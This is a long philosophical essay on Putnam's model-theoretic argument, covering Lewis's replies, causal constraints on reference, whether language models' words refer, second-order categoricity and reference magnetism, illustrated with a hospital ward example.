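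Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems are a distraction. Putnam's argument needs the claim that a world can satisfy a theory unless the world has too few things in it or the theory is inconsistent. This can be shown by taking any model of the theory, pairing its objects with things in the world, and reinterpreting the theory's terms to apply to those things. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems add only that, if the world is infinite, it doesn't matter which infinite size it has. Lewis remarks that it would have been incredible enough if an ideal theory could be wrong only about how many things there are.

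Lewis also notes that the argument requires the theory only to be consistent, not ideal. He thinks it depends on an assumption about how words get their reference. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, the name refers to whoever did them. This works because the detective's other words already refer. *Global descriptivism* is Lewis's term for the view that our whole vocabulary gets its reference this way at once, so that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. On that view, it is almost impossible for the theory to be false. Lewis takes this as a refutation of global descriptivism, not as a discovery about truth.

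Lewis credits the basic idea to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell half a century earlier. Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, that is, how things are arranged by some relation whose nature is unknown to us. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that any collection with the right number of things can have any structure we like. Russell's view therefore implies that we know nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains.

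Newman considered the answer that most of these relations are fictitious because they are only lists of pairs. Suppose we want one of four objects to be related to each of the other three. We could list the three pairs, but we could also name the objects a, α, β and γ and use the relation "is denoted by a letter from a different alphabet", which is trivial but isn't a list. Russell would then have to say that the real relation is more *important* than this one, and Newman saw no basis for ranking relations by importance when we know nothing else about them. He concluded that we must have direct knowledge of at least one relation, perhaps something like being causally next to each other. Newman's argument is about knowledge rather than reference, but like Putnam's, it relies on how easily we can find relations that fit a given pattern.

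### What Putnam concluded

Putnam thought that a certain picture of language implies radical indeterminacy, so that, for all we can tell, "cat" refers to cherries. He didn't believe this conclusion, and he took it as a reason to reject the picture.

Putnam argues that we go wrong when we describe everything about how people use their language, imagine all the possible models existing independently of any description, and then ask which of them the language is about. In asking this, we have already assumed that a language whose use is completely specified could still lack an interpretation. Putnam calls this assumption "the fatal step" and writes that "either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

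Putnam can therefore say that a permuted model, such as one in which "cat" stands for the dogs and "dog" for the cats, is unintended because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs. He argues that the metaphysical realist can't give this answer, because for the realist the sentence "'cat' refers to cats" belongs to a language that itself still needs an interpretation.

Putnam replaces the rejected picture with the proposal that to understand a language is to master ways of verifying its sentences. He takes the idea from intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics which holds that we understand a statement when we can recognise a proof of it, but he does not want to give up the classical mathematics that intuitionists reject. He had already named the resulting position *internal realism* in 1977. An internal realist can say that words correspond to things, as part of a scientific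 account of how speakers deal with their surroundings, but not that there is a further correspondence under which the ideal theory might be false. In *The metaphysics of the model-theoretic argument*, Hodesdon (2018) reads Putnam as wanting to undermine the debate between the two kinds of realist more than to win it.

The drawback is that truth depends on what we could verify. Putnam accepts that some facts will be "soft", depending partly on our interests and decisions, and suggests that "V = L" may be one of them. Lewis thinks this concedes far too much. Even if the argument worked, he says, the world and its parts would still exist independently of us, and the only problem would be that there were too many interpretations. He also asks why Putnam exempts believers in mysterious mental powers from his argument. If holding a cat in our hands can't make a word refer to her, it is hard to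 see how grasping her with a sixth sense could.

Putnam's conclusion is much less alarming than his premises when applied to the hospital ward. "Patient" stands for Ana and Ben because of how the staff use the word, and the reading on which it stands for the carts is a misreading. The case of a machine is less clear. Putnam discusses psychologists who compare the brain to a computer with an internal language, and he asks how the predicates of that language come to have extensions in the outside world if the program for using it refers only to what is inside the computer.

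## Can causes or other constraints fix reference, or are they just more theory?

An obvious answer to Putnam's question about the computer is that things outside it cause some of what happens inside it. People are connected to the world in the same way. The nurses on the ward say "Ana" because Ana, not cart c1, is in front of them, so a reading on which "Ana" stands for c1 looks like a plain mistake. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, states this idea as a *causal constraint*, which says that no interpretation is intended if it violates the appropriate causal links between our words and things. Permuted readings usually violate this constraint. For example, "cat" may now stand for bits of unrelated matter that never caused anybody to say "cat".

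Button notes two limits. Numbers, if they exist, cause nothing, so a permutation that shuffles only numbers leaves every causal connection unchanged. It is also very hard to say which connections are "appropriate". In Putnam's example, most people's beliefs about electrons probably come from textbooks, but "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. A causal theorist can reply that only certain kinds of causal chain count, but must then say which. Putnam thinks the causal proposal fails even if someone can specify the right kinds.

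### Reinterpreting "causes"

Putnam helped invent the causal theory. He and Saul Kripke had argued that people can refer to something they know little about, because a historical chain of speakers connects them to it. In *Models and Reality* he points out that this theory assumed somebody could already single out a thing to name it. The theory explained how speakers pass reference on, but not how any word, or even a pointing gesture, comes to refer in the first place.

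Other philosophers then tried to explain reference in terms of causes. Putnam replies that this only adds sentences to our total theory, and that "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as "cat". For example, we can add two words to the ward, the "Ana" on a wristband and the "One" painted on cart c1. The theory now includes the sentence "a word refers to a thing if and only if the thing causes people to use the word". We apply the same swap, exchanging Ana with c1 and Ben with c2, and leave the two words unchanged.

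| Symbol | Intended extension | Extension after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Ana with "Ana"; c1 with "One" | c1 with "Ana"; Ana with "One" |
| Refers | "Ana" with Ana; "One" with c1 | "Ana" with c1; "One" with Ana |

The causal theory of reference is true on both readings. So is "Ana causes people to use the word 'Ana'", because the name now stands for c1 and c1 bears the new relation to the word. Putnam concludes that the theory can't help unless "causes" is "already glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue". His reply, known as *just more theory*, amounts to this argument:

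1. A causal constraint can fix reference only if we impose it.
2. We impose it by accepting a theory of how causes fix reference.
3. That theory is a set of sentences, and a permutation that adjusts "causes" along with every other word leaves all of them true.
4. So the causal constraint excludes none of the permuted interpretations.

If this argument works, it applies to much more than causes. Suppose someone says that the nurses would have stopped talking about "Ana" if Ana had gone home, but not if someone had wheeled c1 away. Putnam treats "if this had happened, that would have happened" as another predicate relating types of event. He then argues that in some model, this predicate has an interpretation that makes true exactly the conditionals in our theory.

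Button also describes a constraint proposed by Vann McGee. An interpretation must give each sentence a truth value in every possible situation, and certain names must stand for the same object wherever that object exists and for nothing elsewhere. The swap passes this test if the same four objects exist in every state of the ward. But suppose that in some possible situation c1 exists and Ana was never born. "Ana exists" is then false on the intended reading but true on the swapped one, where "Ana" stands for c1. McGee's constraint therefore excludes this swap, provided Putnam cannot reply that the word "possible" is also open to reinterpretation.

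### Conforming to a constraint

Lewis rejects premise 2. Let C be whatever constraint makes reference determinate, and let C-theory be our account of how C works. Putnam assumes that an interpretation satisfies C if it makes C-theory true, but Lewis argues that it has to conform to C itself. In the ward, the swapped reading makes the causal theory true, but c1 doesn't cause anybody to say "Ana". A reading that assigns c1 to "Ana" therefore violates the causal constraint, however we interpret the word "causes". Lewis credits Michael Devitt, who had made the point a year earlier while defending a causal theory.

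Lewis thinks people doubt this easy distinction partly because the rules of philosophical debate favour sceptics. A challenger asks how words can refer determinately, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words in that description got their reference. Repeating the first answer begs the question, and any new answer faces the same challenge. Lewis's point is that the respondent can't win the debate but may still have described the right constraint, in words that refer determinately because of that constraint.

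Lewis takes another source of doubt more seriously, the idea that we make the correct theory of reference correct because language is a human convention and we can refer however we like. Putnam writes that "we interpret our languages or nothing does." If constraints on reference held only because we stipulated them, the just-more-theory reply would succeed, since a stipulation is something we say or think and is therefore part of our total theory. Lewis concludes that reference doesn't rest on stipulation, and that what we say and think settles neither what we refer to nor how reference is fixed.

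This diagnosis might also explain why Putnam exempts people who believe in mysterious mental powers. Perhaps he thinks they can deny that all constraints on reference come from us. Lewis answers that someone who believes only in natural causes can deny it too. He seems right, since children learn to use names long before they could stipulate anything about causation, and no nurse ever decided that causes should matter to what "Ana" refers to. But Lewis then has to accept facts about reference that no speaker established, and Putnam thinks it is wishful to hope that the world will fix the extensions of our words when we can't.

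Lewis prefers what he calls *causal descriptivism* to a causal constraint on reference. On this view, the causal connection is part of the description a speaker associates with a word. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm may still believe that beeches are the source of their use of the word "beech", and this belief helps to determine what the word refers to. The view covers the cases where causal theories work, and it can be combined with ordinary descriptions where they don't. But Lewis admits that it is just more theory, so he looks to the difference between natural and gerrymandered properties for a constraint that can answer Putnam's argument. He advises causal theorists not to replace their real constraint with his descriptions.

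*A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* argues that Lewis concedes too much when he agrees with Putnam that, under global descriptivism, an ideal theory would have to be true. According to the note, that conclusion doesn't follow on the only reasonable reading of global descriptivism.

In *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, Reynolds defends Putnam by treating his argument as aimed at *indirect realism*, roughly the view that we perceive external things only by way of something in the mind. Putnam later redirected his argument at this view, and Reynolds thinks Putnam's replies to the causal theory make better sense in that setting. If a nurse directly perceives only an inner image of Ana, she can't just observe the causal connection between Ana and the image. Reynolds suggests that causal theorists should therefore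 hold that we perceive things like Ana directly.

### Is Putnam begging the question?

Many critics object that Putnam can dismiss the causal theory as more theory only if he assumes that it is false. In *Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument Reconstructed*, Douven (1999) agrees that Putnam assumes this but thinks he is entitled to, because he is trying to derive a contradiction from it. In *Reasoning about Non-Actual Possibilities*, Pérez Otero (2002) sets out the steps of the argument before criticising them.

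Douven ascribes three beliefs to the realist: any empirical theory, even an ideal one, might be false; truth is correspondence between words and the world; and theories of reference are empirical theories, to be judged like theories in the natural sciences. Let N be the claim that causation, or some other natural relation, fixes reference. If N is empirical, it might be false. In a possible situation where N is false, nothing singles out one correspondence between words and things as the intended one, so Douven's realist has to say that a theory is true there as long as some correspondence makes it true. But N is consistent, so if the world is infinite, some correspondence makes N true. N is then true in a situation where we supposed it was false, so the three beliefs can't all be right.

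This version also explains why the argument doesn't work against people who believe in mysterious powers. The argument starts from the belief that theories of reference are empirical, which those people don't hold.

Pérez Otero has a small worry about how the argument begins. "Water is H₂O" is empirical and might turn out to be false, but many realists think that if it is true, there is no possible situation in which it is false. N could likewise be fallible without being false in any possible situation. He doesn't press this, because N may well not be a truth of that kind.

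Pérez Otero's main objection is to the claim that any correspondence is enough for truth when nothing singles one out. Douven grants this claim to Putnam and shows what follows, without really defending it. Pérez Otero replies that a realist who knows the theorems has no reason to accept it, since it makes truth far too easy. In the ward example, "no patient has been hit" and "a patient has been hit" are each consistent, so both would be true if any correspondence were enough. A realist could just as well require a sentence to be true on *every* correspondence. N would then fail to be true in Douven's situation, and there would be no contradiction.

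Pérez Otero adds that even a realist who accepted the claim about the actual world needn't extend it to all possible situations. Doing so would make it a matter of luck that truth differs from mere consistency. *Douven on Putnam's model-theoretic argument* (2003) also concludes that the reconstruction fails. Douven seems to clear Putnam of arguing in a circle, but only by using a premise that realists can easily reject.

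### Reference and greference

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raises a different problem for the realist. He argues that any relation of reference has a rival, *greference*, which is fixed in a parallel way, and that only a basic normative fact could make one of them the correct one. A basic normative fact is a fact about what we ought to do or think that has no further explanation.

We can build such a rival for the ward. A thing *gauses* the use of a word if its partner in the swap causes that use. Ana causes people to say "Ana", so c1 gauses them to say it. "Ana" refers to Ana because she causes its use, and it grefers to c1 because c1 gauses its use. A sentence is *gtrue* if it is true when we interpret its words by greference. The same sentences are true and gtrue, so a person who tries to say only true things could say exactly the same sentences as a person who tries to say only gtrue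 things.

This rival doesn't depend on reinterpreting anything. "Causes" means causation throughout, as Lewis wants, and both relations exist. Interpreting words by reference conforms to the causal constraint, and interpreting them by greference conforms to a gausal one. Lewis's distinction between satisfying C-theory and conforming to C therefore doesn't explain why causation should be the relation that determines what the nurses are talking about.

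A realist might reply that causation is a more natural relation than gausation. But we can define "gnatural" so that gausation is more gnatural than causation. The realist might instead say that causation explains why a nurse who hears "Ana needs her tablets" walks over to Ana's bed, but we can define a matching relation of "gexplaining". Greference has a counterpart to any advantage the realist claims for reference, and if each advantage needs a further one to show that it counts, the regress never ends.

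A defender of Lewis can refuse to enter a regress of justifications. If some relations are objectively more natural than others, causation has an advantage that gausation lacks. Gausation has a different property with a similar name, which is no reason to doubt that naturalness matters. Demanding a further justification at every step seems to let the challenger win whatever the defender says. The defender can also say that "refers" is our word for one of these relations. Asking whether "refers" stands for the correct relation would then be like asking whether a metre is the correct length for a metre.

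These replies seem good enough to defend the claim that "Ana" refers to Ana. But they don't explain why anybody should care about reference rather than greference, and Dasgupta's appeal to something normative is more persuasive here. We want the sentence "no patient is hit" to be about patients because it is bad for Ana to be injured, and a dent in a cart matters much less. But this is a familiar fact about people, so perhaps we don't need a special normative fact about language. Dasgupta's opponent could define "gbad" too. That would leave the question of why we should avoid what is bad rather than what is gbad, and it isn't obvious that this question needs an answer.

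### Machines with sensors

Suppose the robot has a bumper that closes a switch on contact, and a camera that reads the label on whatever is in front of it. When the robot bumps c1, the two devices together write "Hit(c1)" into a record, and a checker compares the record with the specification. The wiring connects the collision to the record. This connection isn't a sentence in the checker's theory, so reinterpreting the theory doesn't change it.

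Putnam directs his question about the brain's internal language at what artificial intelligence researchers called *procedural semantics*, the view that the brain's understanding of the language consists entirely in its program for using it. He allows that psychologists may need to describe some internal sentences as the products of devices that convert information from the environment into signals, and that this may be what causal theorists are looking for. He thinks such a description would be worthwhile science, but he denies that any further empirical theory could explain how the whole representation, including its account of the sensors, refers determinately.

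Lewis's answer also applies to the bumper. It works whether or not anyone has a theory of it, and an interpretation must fit the actual wiring. On the swapped reading, "Hit(c1)" means that something has happened to Ana, though nothing that happened to Ana produced the report. A causal constraint rules out that reading. It also counts against reading "Hit" as "has a squeaky wheel", because squeaking doesn't close the switch.

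The wiring leaves other readings open. Contact compresses the bumper, the bumper closes the switch, and the switch sends a current. Each event helps cause the entry in the record, so "Hit" could stand for any of them. They normally occur together, but if the switch sticks closed, the record will show a hit when there was no contact. The entry is then false if "Hit" means contact, but true if it means that the switch is closed. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island raised the same problem because it tracked the current to the electromagnet rather than the position of the valve. We call the indicator wrong because its users needed to know about the valve, which we couldn't learn by inspecting the wires.

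The camera has a similar problem with patients. If it recognises Ana by her wristband, and the wristband falls onto c2, the checker will record c2 as a patient. That record is wrong if "Patient" stands for patients, but not if it stands for things with wristbands on them. A better camera would distinguish some of these cases, but a chain of causes would still lie between Ana and the record.

A specification also covers future collisions, which can't have caused any signals yet. Past collisions can fix what "Hit" stands for in future cases only if something determines which new events are of the same kind. The specification also needs "not" and "for all", but no sensor responds to either.

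### Words learned from text

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words could refer to things even if the model was trained only on text and has no bumper or camera. They draw on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not just on what is in the speaker's head.

They imagine a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which is false: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke repeats this in a text message. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, but his message is still a false statement about Peano, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. People who can't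 tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, partly because they defer to experts who can.

Language models learn from words that have histories like this, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that those histories may be enough for the models' own words to refer. A model would have to belong to the relevant linguistic community, but it wouldn't need access to the histories, since Luke has no access to his either. They think a model's fluent, ordinary use of language is evidence that it does belong, though they don't claim to have settled the question.

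Mandelkern and Linzen also consider the objection that a speaker has to draw the right inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. But connections between words are the kind of thing language models are best placed to learn. Another objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer to something. If this means intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case shows that it isn't required, since his beliefs fit Gödel. A third is that some words might have no determinate reference for a model trained on text from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such indeterminacy may be common, but say that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

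Their argument is about the words a model produces. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and their argument doesn't establish what the model's internal states represent. If a language model writes a specification containing the word "patient", the history of that word could connect it to patients, just as it would if an engineer had written it. The connection may be lost if a programmer then defines "patient" as whatever a particular classifier labels a patient.

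Reference this easy to achieve is also compatible with a great deal of error. Luke refers to Peano even though nearly everything he would say about him is wrong. A language model's word "harm" could refer to harm even if the model regularly failed to recognise it, and a robot whose word "patient" refers to patients could still mistake Ben for a cart.

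## Does second-order logic single out the intended model?

Since numbers cause nothing, a causal constraint can't exclude the non-standard numbers in unintended models of PA. Another proposal is to change the logic. First-order induction covers only those sets of numbers that some formula picks out. In *second-order logic*, quantifiers also range over sets of objects and relations between them, so a single axiom can cover every set:

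*∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(S(x)))) → ∀x X(x))*

S(x) is the successor of x, the next number. The axiom means that if a set contains 0, and contains the successor of everything in it, then it contains every number. The other two axioms are that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. The three make up second-order Peano arithmetic, or PA₂. It needs no axioms for addition and multiplication, because second-order logic can define both from the successor.

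The set of ordinary numbers contains 0 and the successor of everything in it. By the axiom, it therefore contains everything in the domain, so the domain has no number c larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Dedekind's theorem

Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two structures satisfying these axioms are isomorphic. Let one have the domain N, with zero 0 and successor S, and let the other have the domain M, with zero 0* and successor S*. We define a function f from N to M by recursion:

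*f(0) = 0\* and f(S(x)) = S\*(f(x))*

Induction in N shows that f has a value for every member of N. It sends zero to zero and preserves successors by construction, so we only have to show that it pairs N one-to-one with all of M.

The set of things f reaches contains 0*, and if it contains f(x), it also contains S*(f(x)), which is f(S(x)). By induction in M, the set is all of M.

We show by induction in N that f never gives two numbers the same value. Everything in N other than 0 is a successor, and f sends successors to successors. Since 0* is not a successor, only 0 has the value 0*. Now suppose that only x has the value f(x), and that f(S(x)) = f(z). Then z can't be 0, so z = S(w) for some w, and S*(f(x)) = S*(f(w)). Different members of M have different successors, so f(x) = f(w). Hence w = x, and z = S(x).

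Only the step in M fails in first-order logic. If M contained c, f would reach only M's ordinary members. These would form a set that violates induction, but first-order induction doesn't cover that set.

### What "every set" ranges over

The proof assumes that "for all X" covers every set of objects in the domain, which logicians call the *full* semantics. Kearney (2020) describes the alternative in *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity*. A *Henkin model*, named after the logician Leon Henkin, comes with a chosen collection of sets and relations, and its second-order quantifiers range only over that collection. The collection must satisfy the *comprehension* axioms, which require that for every formula there is a set of exactly the things the formula is true of, but it may still leave out most sets of objects in the domain.

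Under Henkin semantics, second-order logic behaves like first-order logic. Compactness holds, so we can add "c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, …" to PA₂ and get a Henkin model with non-standard numbers, just as we did for PA. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems also hold, so PA₂ has Henkin models of every infinite size. The induction axiom is true in all of these models. In those with non-standard numbers, it is true because the set of ordinary numbers is missing from the collection of sets that the second-order quantifiers range over.

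A defender of the categoricity theorem therefore has to insist on full semantics. But Picollo and Waxman (2023) note in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* that Gödel's theorems imply that full second-order logic has no complete proof system. Suppose it had one, with proofs that a computer could check. All full models of PA₂ are isomorphic, so each sentence of arithmetic is true in all of them or false in all of them. There would then be a proof either that PA₂ implies the sentence or that it implies its negation. A computer could settle every question in arithmetic by searching through all possible proofs, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

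The usual rules of proof are the same under both semantics, and Henkin showed that they prove exactly the sentences that are true in every Henkin model. So a proof checker can't use anything that holds only in full models. For example, if PA₂ has full models, "PA₂ is consistent" is true in all of them, but nobody can prove it from PA₂ because it is false in some Henkin models of PA₂, just as "PA is consistent" is false in some models of PA.

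### "Full" as more theory

In 1980 Putnam objected that the intended interpretation of second-order logic "is not fixed by the use of the formalism". People who mean every set and people who mean only the sets in some Henkin collection could write the same axioms and accept the same proofs. We could say that in a full model the quantifiers range over all subsets of the domain. But "all subsets" is a set-theoretic phrase, and Skolem's countable models show that first-order axioms don't fix what it covers. The categoricity results for second-order set theory also require full semantics, so if we use that theory instead, we have to explain "full" again.

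The explanation also relies on something more complicated than what it is meant to explain. Each real number can be coded as a set of whole numbers, so anyone who can refer to all sets of whole numbers can in effect refer to the real numbers. In a passage that Kearney quotes, Button and Walsh describe the move to full second-order logic as going "out of the frying pan, and into another frying pan", and they consider the second problem, if anything, bigger and worse.

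In the hospital ward example, Lewis could answer Putnam by pointing to real causal connections, but sets don't cause people to say anything. Button and Walsh think it is much less obvious what could make one interpretation better than another in the case of sets, and I agree that the just-more-theory reply is stronger against an appeal to "full" than against an appeal to "causes".

But Putnam's side needs some mathematics too. A first-order formula can have any finite length but can't be infinite, so defining a first-order theory requires the notion of finiteness. Anyone who uses theorems about first-order theories to argue that we have no determinate notion of "finite" is therefore relying on that notion. Button and Walsh credit this point to Bays. It seems to me a good reason not to accept the sceptical conclusion, but it doesn't explain how we come to mean *finite* by "finite".

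In *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, Speitel (2024) tries to provide such an explanation without second-order logic. He adds the quantifier "there are infinitely many" to first-order logic, with two rules for using it. The first lets us infer from "infinitely many things are F" that at least one thing is F, that at least two are, and so on. The second lets us infer "infinitely many things are F" from all those statements together. Speitel proves that only one interpretation of the quantifier makes both rules valid. For arithmetic, he replaces the second rule with a finite one, since nobody can go through infinitely many premises. The new rule lets us infer that there are infinitely many Fs if some relation puts them in an order with a first member and no last one. Adding "no number has infinitely many numbers below it" to PA then excludes every non-standard model.

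Speitel accepts that his proof assumes the quantifier's interpretation depends only on which objects are in the domain, and that it is an open question whether a realist may assume this. Another difficulty is which relations count. In a Henkin model with non-standard numbers, we could read "infinitely many" as true of those sets that some relation *in the collection* orders with a first member and no last one. On this reading, Speitel's finite rules hold for everything in the collection, yet there are not "infinitely many" numbers below c. His rules exclude this reading only if "some relation" already covers all relations.

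### Computable addition

Another idea is to require that "+" and "×" stand for operations a computer could carry out. This excludes non-standard models of PA because, by Tennenbaum's theorem, no countable non-standard model of PA has computable addition. To define computability in such a model, we label its objects with the ordinary whole numbers and treat its addition as an operation on the labels.

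Suppose a program could perform that operation. We number all programs and let pᵢ be the ith prime. Because the model satisfies PA, it contains an object a that is, in the model, the product of the primes pᵢ for every i below c where program i outputs 0 within c steps. Since c is larger than every ordinary number, any ordinary program that really outputs 0 does so within c steps. So for ordinary i, pᵢ divides a if program i outputs 0, and doesn't divide a if program i outputs 1.

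With a program for addition, we could find out whether pᵢ divides a. We would search through the labels for a quotient q and a remainder r smaller than pᵢ such that adding pᵢ copies of q, and then r, gives a. The search always succeeds, because division with remainder works in every model of PA. We could then write a program that runs this test on its own number and outputs 1 if its prime divides a and 0 otherwise. If the prime divides a, the program outputs 1, so the prime doesn't divide a. If the prime doesn't divide a, the program outputs 0, so it does. Hence no program can perform the addition.

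Button and Walsh reply that to take "computable" for granted, we would need a notion of computability sufficiently independent of the arithmetic it is supposed to secure. Such a notion looks hard to find, because a computation is a *finite* series of steps. In a model of set theory whose "whole numbers" include c, a run of c steps counts as finite, and the model's non-standard addition counts as computable. If we may take "finite" for granted, we don't need Tennenbaum's theorem, since we can require that every number has finitely many numbers below it.

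Even if real machines add regardless of how we describe them, using them to identify the intended model also relies on the notion of "finite". All the machines anyone ever builds will perform only finitely many additions, on fairly small numbers. To say what they would do with every other pair of numbers, we have to imagine a machine with unlimited memory that may run for any finite time.

### Categoricity without models

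Charles Parsons and others have looked for a version of Dedekind's theorem that doesn't mention models. We can write the axioms of PA₂ as a formula PA₂(N, 0, S), where N, 0 and S are variables instead of names for particular things. *Internal categoricity* is then a sentence of second-order logic itself:

*For all N₁, 0₁, S₁ and N₂, 0₂, S₂, if PA₂(N₁, 0₁, S₁) and PA₂(N₂, 0₂, S₂), then there is an isomorphism between them.*

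This sentence follows from the ordinary rules of proof, and *An introduction to internal categoricity* (Väänänen, 2022) gives a very short derivation. Let R be the intersection of all relations that pair 0₁ with 0₂ and that, whenever they pair x with y, also pair the successor of x with the successor of y. Comprehension guarantees that R exists, and it is easy to prove by induction that R is the isomorphism.

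The derivation never uses the words "true" or "model", so we need not say whether the semantics is full. Provable sentences are true in every Henkin model, so any two number structures within one Henkin model are isomorphic. Väänänen (2020) states explicitly in *Tracing Internal Categoricity* that this doesn't extend across Henkin models. One Henkin model may contain only ordinary numbers and another may contain c, though the internal categoricity sentence is true in both.

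Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who each do arithmetic with their own words and want to know whether their numbers have the same structure. Suppose Michael had a number c that matched none of Kurt's. Once he had learned Kurt's vocabulary, Michael could define a predicate that is true of exactly those of his own numbers that match one of Kurt's. This predicate is true of Michael's zero, and of the successor of any number it is true of, but not of c, so induction fails for it. If induction holds in each person's arithmetic for every predicate he could learn from the other, their numbers can't differ in this way.

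Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity can be used to show that two speakers share a practice, but can't be used to answer a sceptic about how words get their reference. The two speakers might both be talking about the same non-standard numbers.

### A unique structure with open questions

In *Philosophy and Model Theory* (2018), Button and Walsh explore, without endorsing it, a more ambitious use of the theorem. For each arithmetical sentence φ, we can prove in second-order logic that either φ holds in every number structure or "not φ" does. They call this *intolerance*. If a sentence is determinately true just when it holds in every number structure, then every sentence of arithmetic seems to have a determinate truth value, and the argument uses only ordinary proofs.

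Picollo and Waxman accept that this approach gives a good account of how arithmetic can have a unique structure, but they deny that it settles every truth value. One of their objections is that we can only prove intolerance for each sentence separately. To say that *every* sentence is determinate, we need a general statement that implies all those cases, and they argue that the approach can't supply one. They compare this to PA, where we can prove of each number that it doesn't code a proof of a contradiction, but can't prove that no number does.

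Their other objection applies even to single sentences. Gödel's methods, as refined by J. Barkley Rosser, yield a sentence R that we can neither prove nor refute from PA₂, if PA₂ is consistent. We can still prove that either R holds in every number structure or not-R does. If this means that R is determinately true or determinately false, then something must explain which it is. On the view under discussion, only our axioms and rules of proof could explain this, and they don't decide R.

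Picollo and Waxman compare R to a vague word. On some theories of vagueness, it is determinate that exactly one number of hairs marks the boundary between bald and not bald, but no particular number determinately marks it. Similarly, it can be determinate that there is just one arithmetical structure but indeterminate whether R is true in it.

Kearney uses Henkin models to explain how intolerance is compatible with incompleteness. In some Henkin models of PA₂, all the number structures make R true, and in others they all make it false. The sentence "either all number structures make R true or all make it false" is therefore true in every Henkin model of PA₂, but R is true only in some.

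I find the second objection convincing against anyone who thinks that only axioms and proofs fix mathematical meaning. A realist who thinks the numbers themselves settle R can reject that assumption, but then internal categoricity isn't what makes arithmetic determinate.

### What categoricity arguments have achieved

Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, compare what various people wanted from these theorems with what they got. Dedekind did not doubt that his concept of number was determinate. He wanted to describe the numbers using only what he regarded as logic, without appealing to intuitions about space or time, and Maddy and Väänänen think he succeeded. They think categoricity arguments have worked better in historical cases like this, where people were reflecting on questions within mathematics, than in recent attempts to settle metaphysical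 questions.

Parsons wanted Kurt to show that his numbers match Michael's using only first-order resources. Väänänen has proved first-order versions of internal categoricity, but each needs an extra assumption. In one version, Kurt has to reason from a third arithmetic that covers both his numbers and Michael's. In another, he must already know that he and Michael are talking about the same objects. Maddy and Väänänen doubt that Kurt is entitled to either assumption, and conclude that Parsons's argument "can't yet be judged a success".

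*Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* also asks whether ordinary people have the concept that the theorems describe. It cites experiments by Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, who showed college students a picture proof, using dots arranged in ever larger squares, that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The students they then questioned understood the claim and readily extended it to nearby numbers. But when asked whether it might fail for some large number, only a third of those with mathematical training, and fewer than a tenth of the others, ruled this out. Nearly 40 per cent of the untrained students found such a counterexample plausible.

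Maddy and Väänänen treat these results as preliminary. If the results hold up, the everyday concept of number may not include full induction, and no categoricity theorem could show otherwise, because all such theorems assume induction. This matters less for a formal specification, whose writers can state the induction axiom.

### Patients and carts again

Even with full semantics, categoricity fixes a structure only up to isomorphism. If we exchange 0 and 1 and adjust the successor function to match, the result is still a model of PA₂. Mathematicians rarely mind, because arithmetic doesn't depend on which objects serve as the numbers. But a hospital needs its specification to be about its actual patients.

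Second-order logic can't rule out an interpretation that swaps the patients with the carts. The ward has four objects and therefore sixteen sets of objects. We can define each set with a formula such as "x is Ana or x is c2", using variables for any objects without names, so comprehension already guarantees all sixteen. Full and Henkin semantics therefore agree about the ward, and "every set" is unambiguous there. The swap only reshuffles these sets and the relations, so second-order sentences about the ward keep their truth values, just as first-order ones do.

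## Do natural properties fix what our words mean?

Logic can't exclude the swap because it treats all sets of objects alike. A predicate can stand for {Ana, c2} just as it can stand for {Ana, Ben}, although Ana has far more in common with Ben than with the cart c2. Lewis based his answer to Putnam on this difference. He suggested that our words refer to classes of things that really resemble each other, unless the way we use the words strongly favours something else.

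### Balancing fit and naturalness

Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists though he wasn't one himself. Merrill thought a word can refer to a class only if the class has boundaries that come from the nature of things. Lewis thought naturalness comes in degrees, and ranked the silver things highest, followed by the metal things, the green things and the grue things. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some moment t, or blue from then on. Lewis thought even the grue things are an elite compared with the members of a class picked at random.

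An interpretation must also fit what people say. Lewis proposed that the intended interpretation is the one that best balances making our beliefs true against assigning natural classes to our words. Philosophers now call this view *reference magnetism*, and an interpretation is more *eligible* if it assigns more natural things. Since naturalness is only one consideration, we can still refer to very odd things, such as Lewis's example of the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He admits that the balance is vague and that some indeterminacy will remain. For instance, rabbits may be hardly more natural than undetached rabbit parts.

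Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, such as mass and charge, so anyone who takes physics at face value accepts that some properties are special. He also insisted, as he did about causes, that an interpretation must conform to the naturalness constraint itself, not just make a theory of naturalness true.

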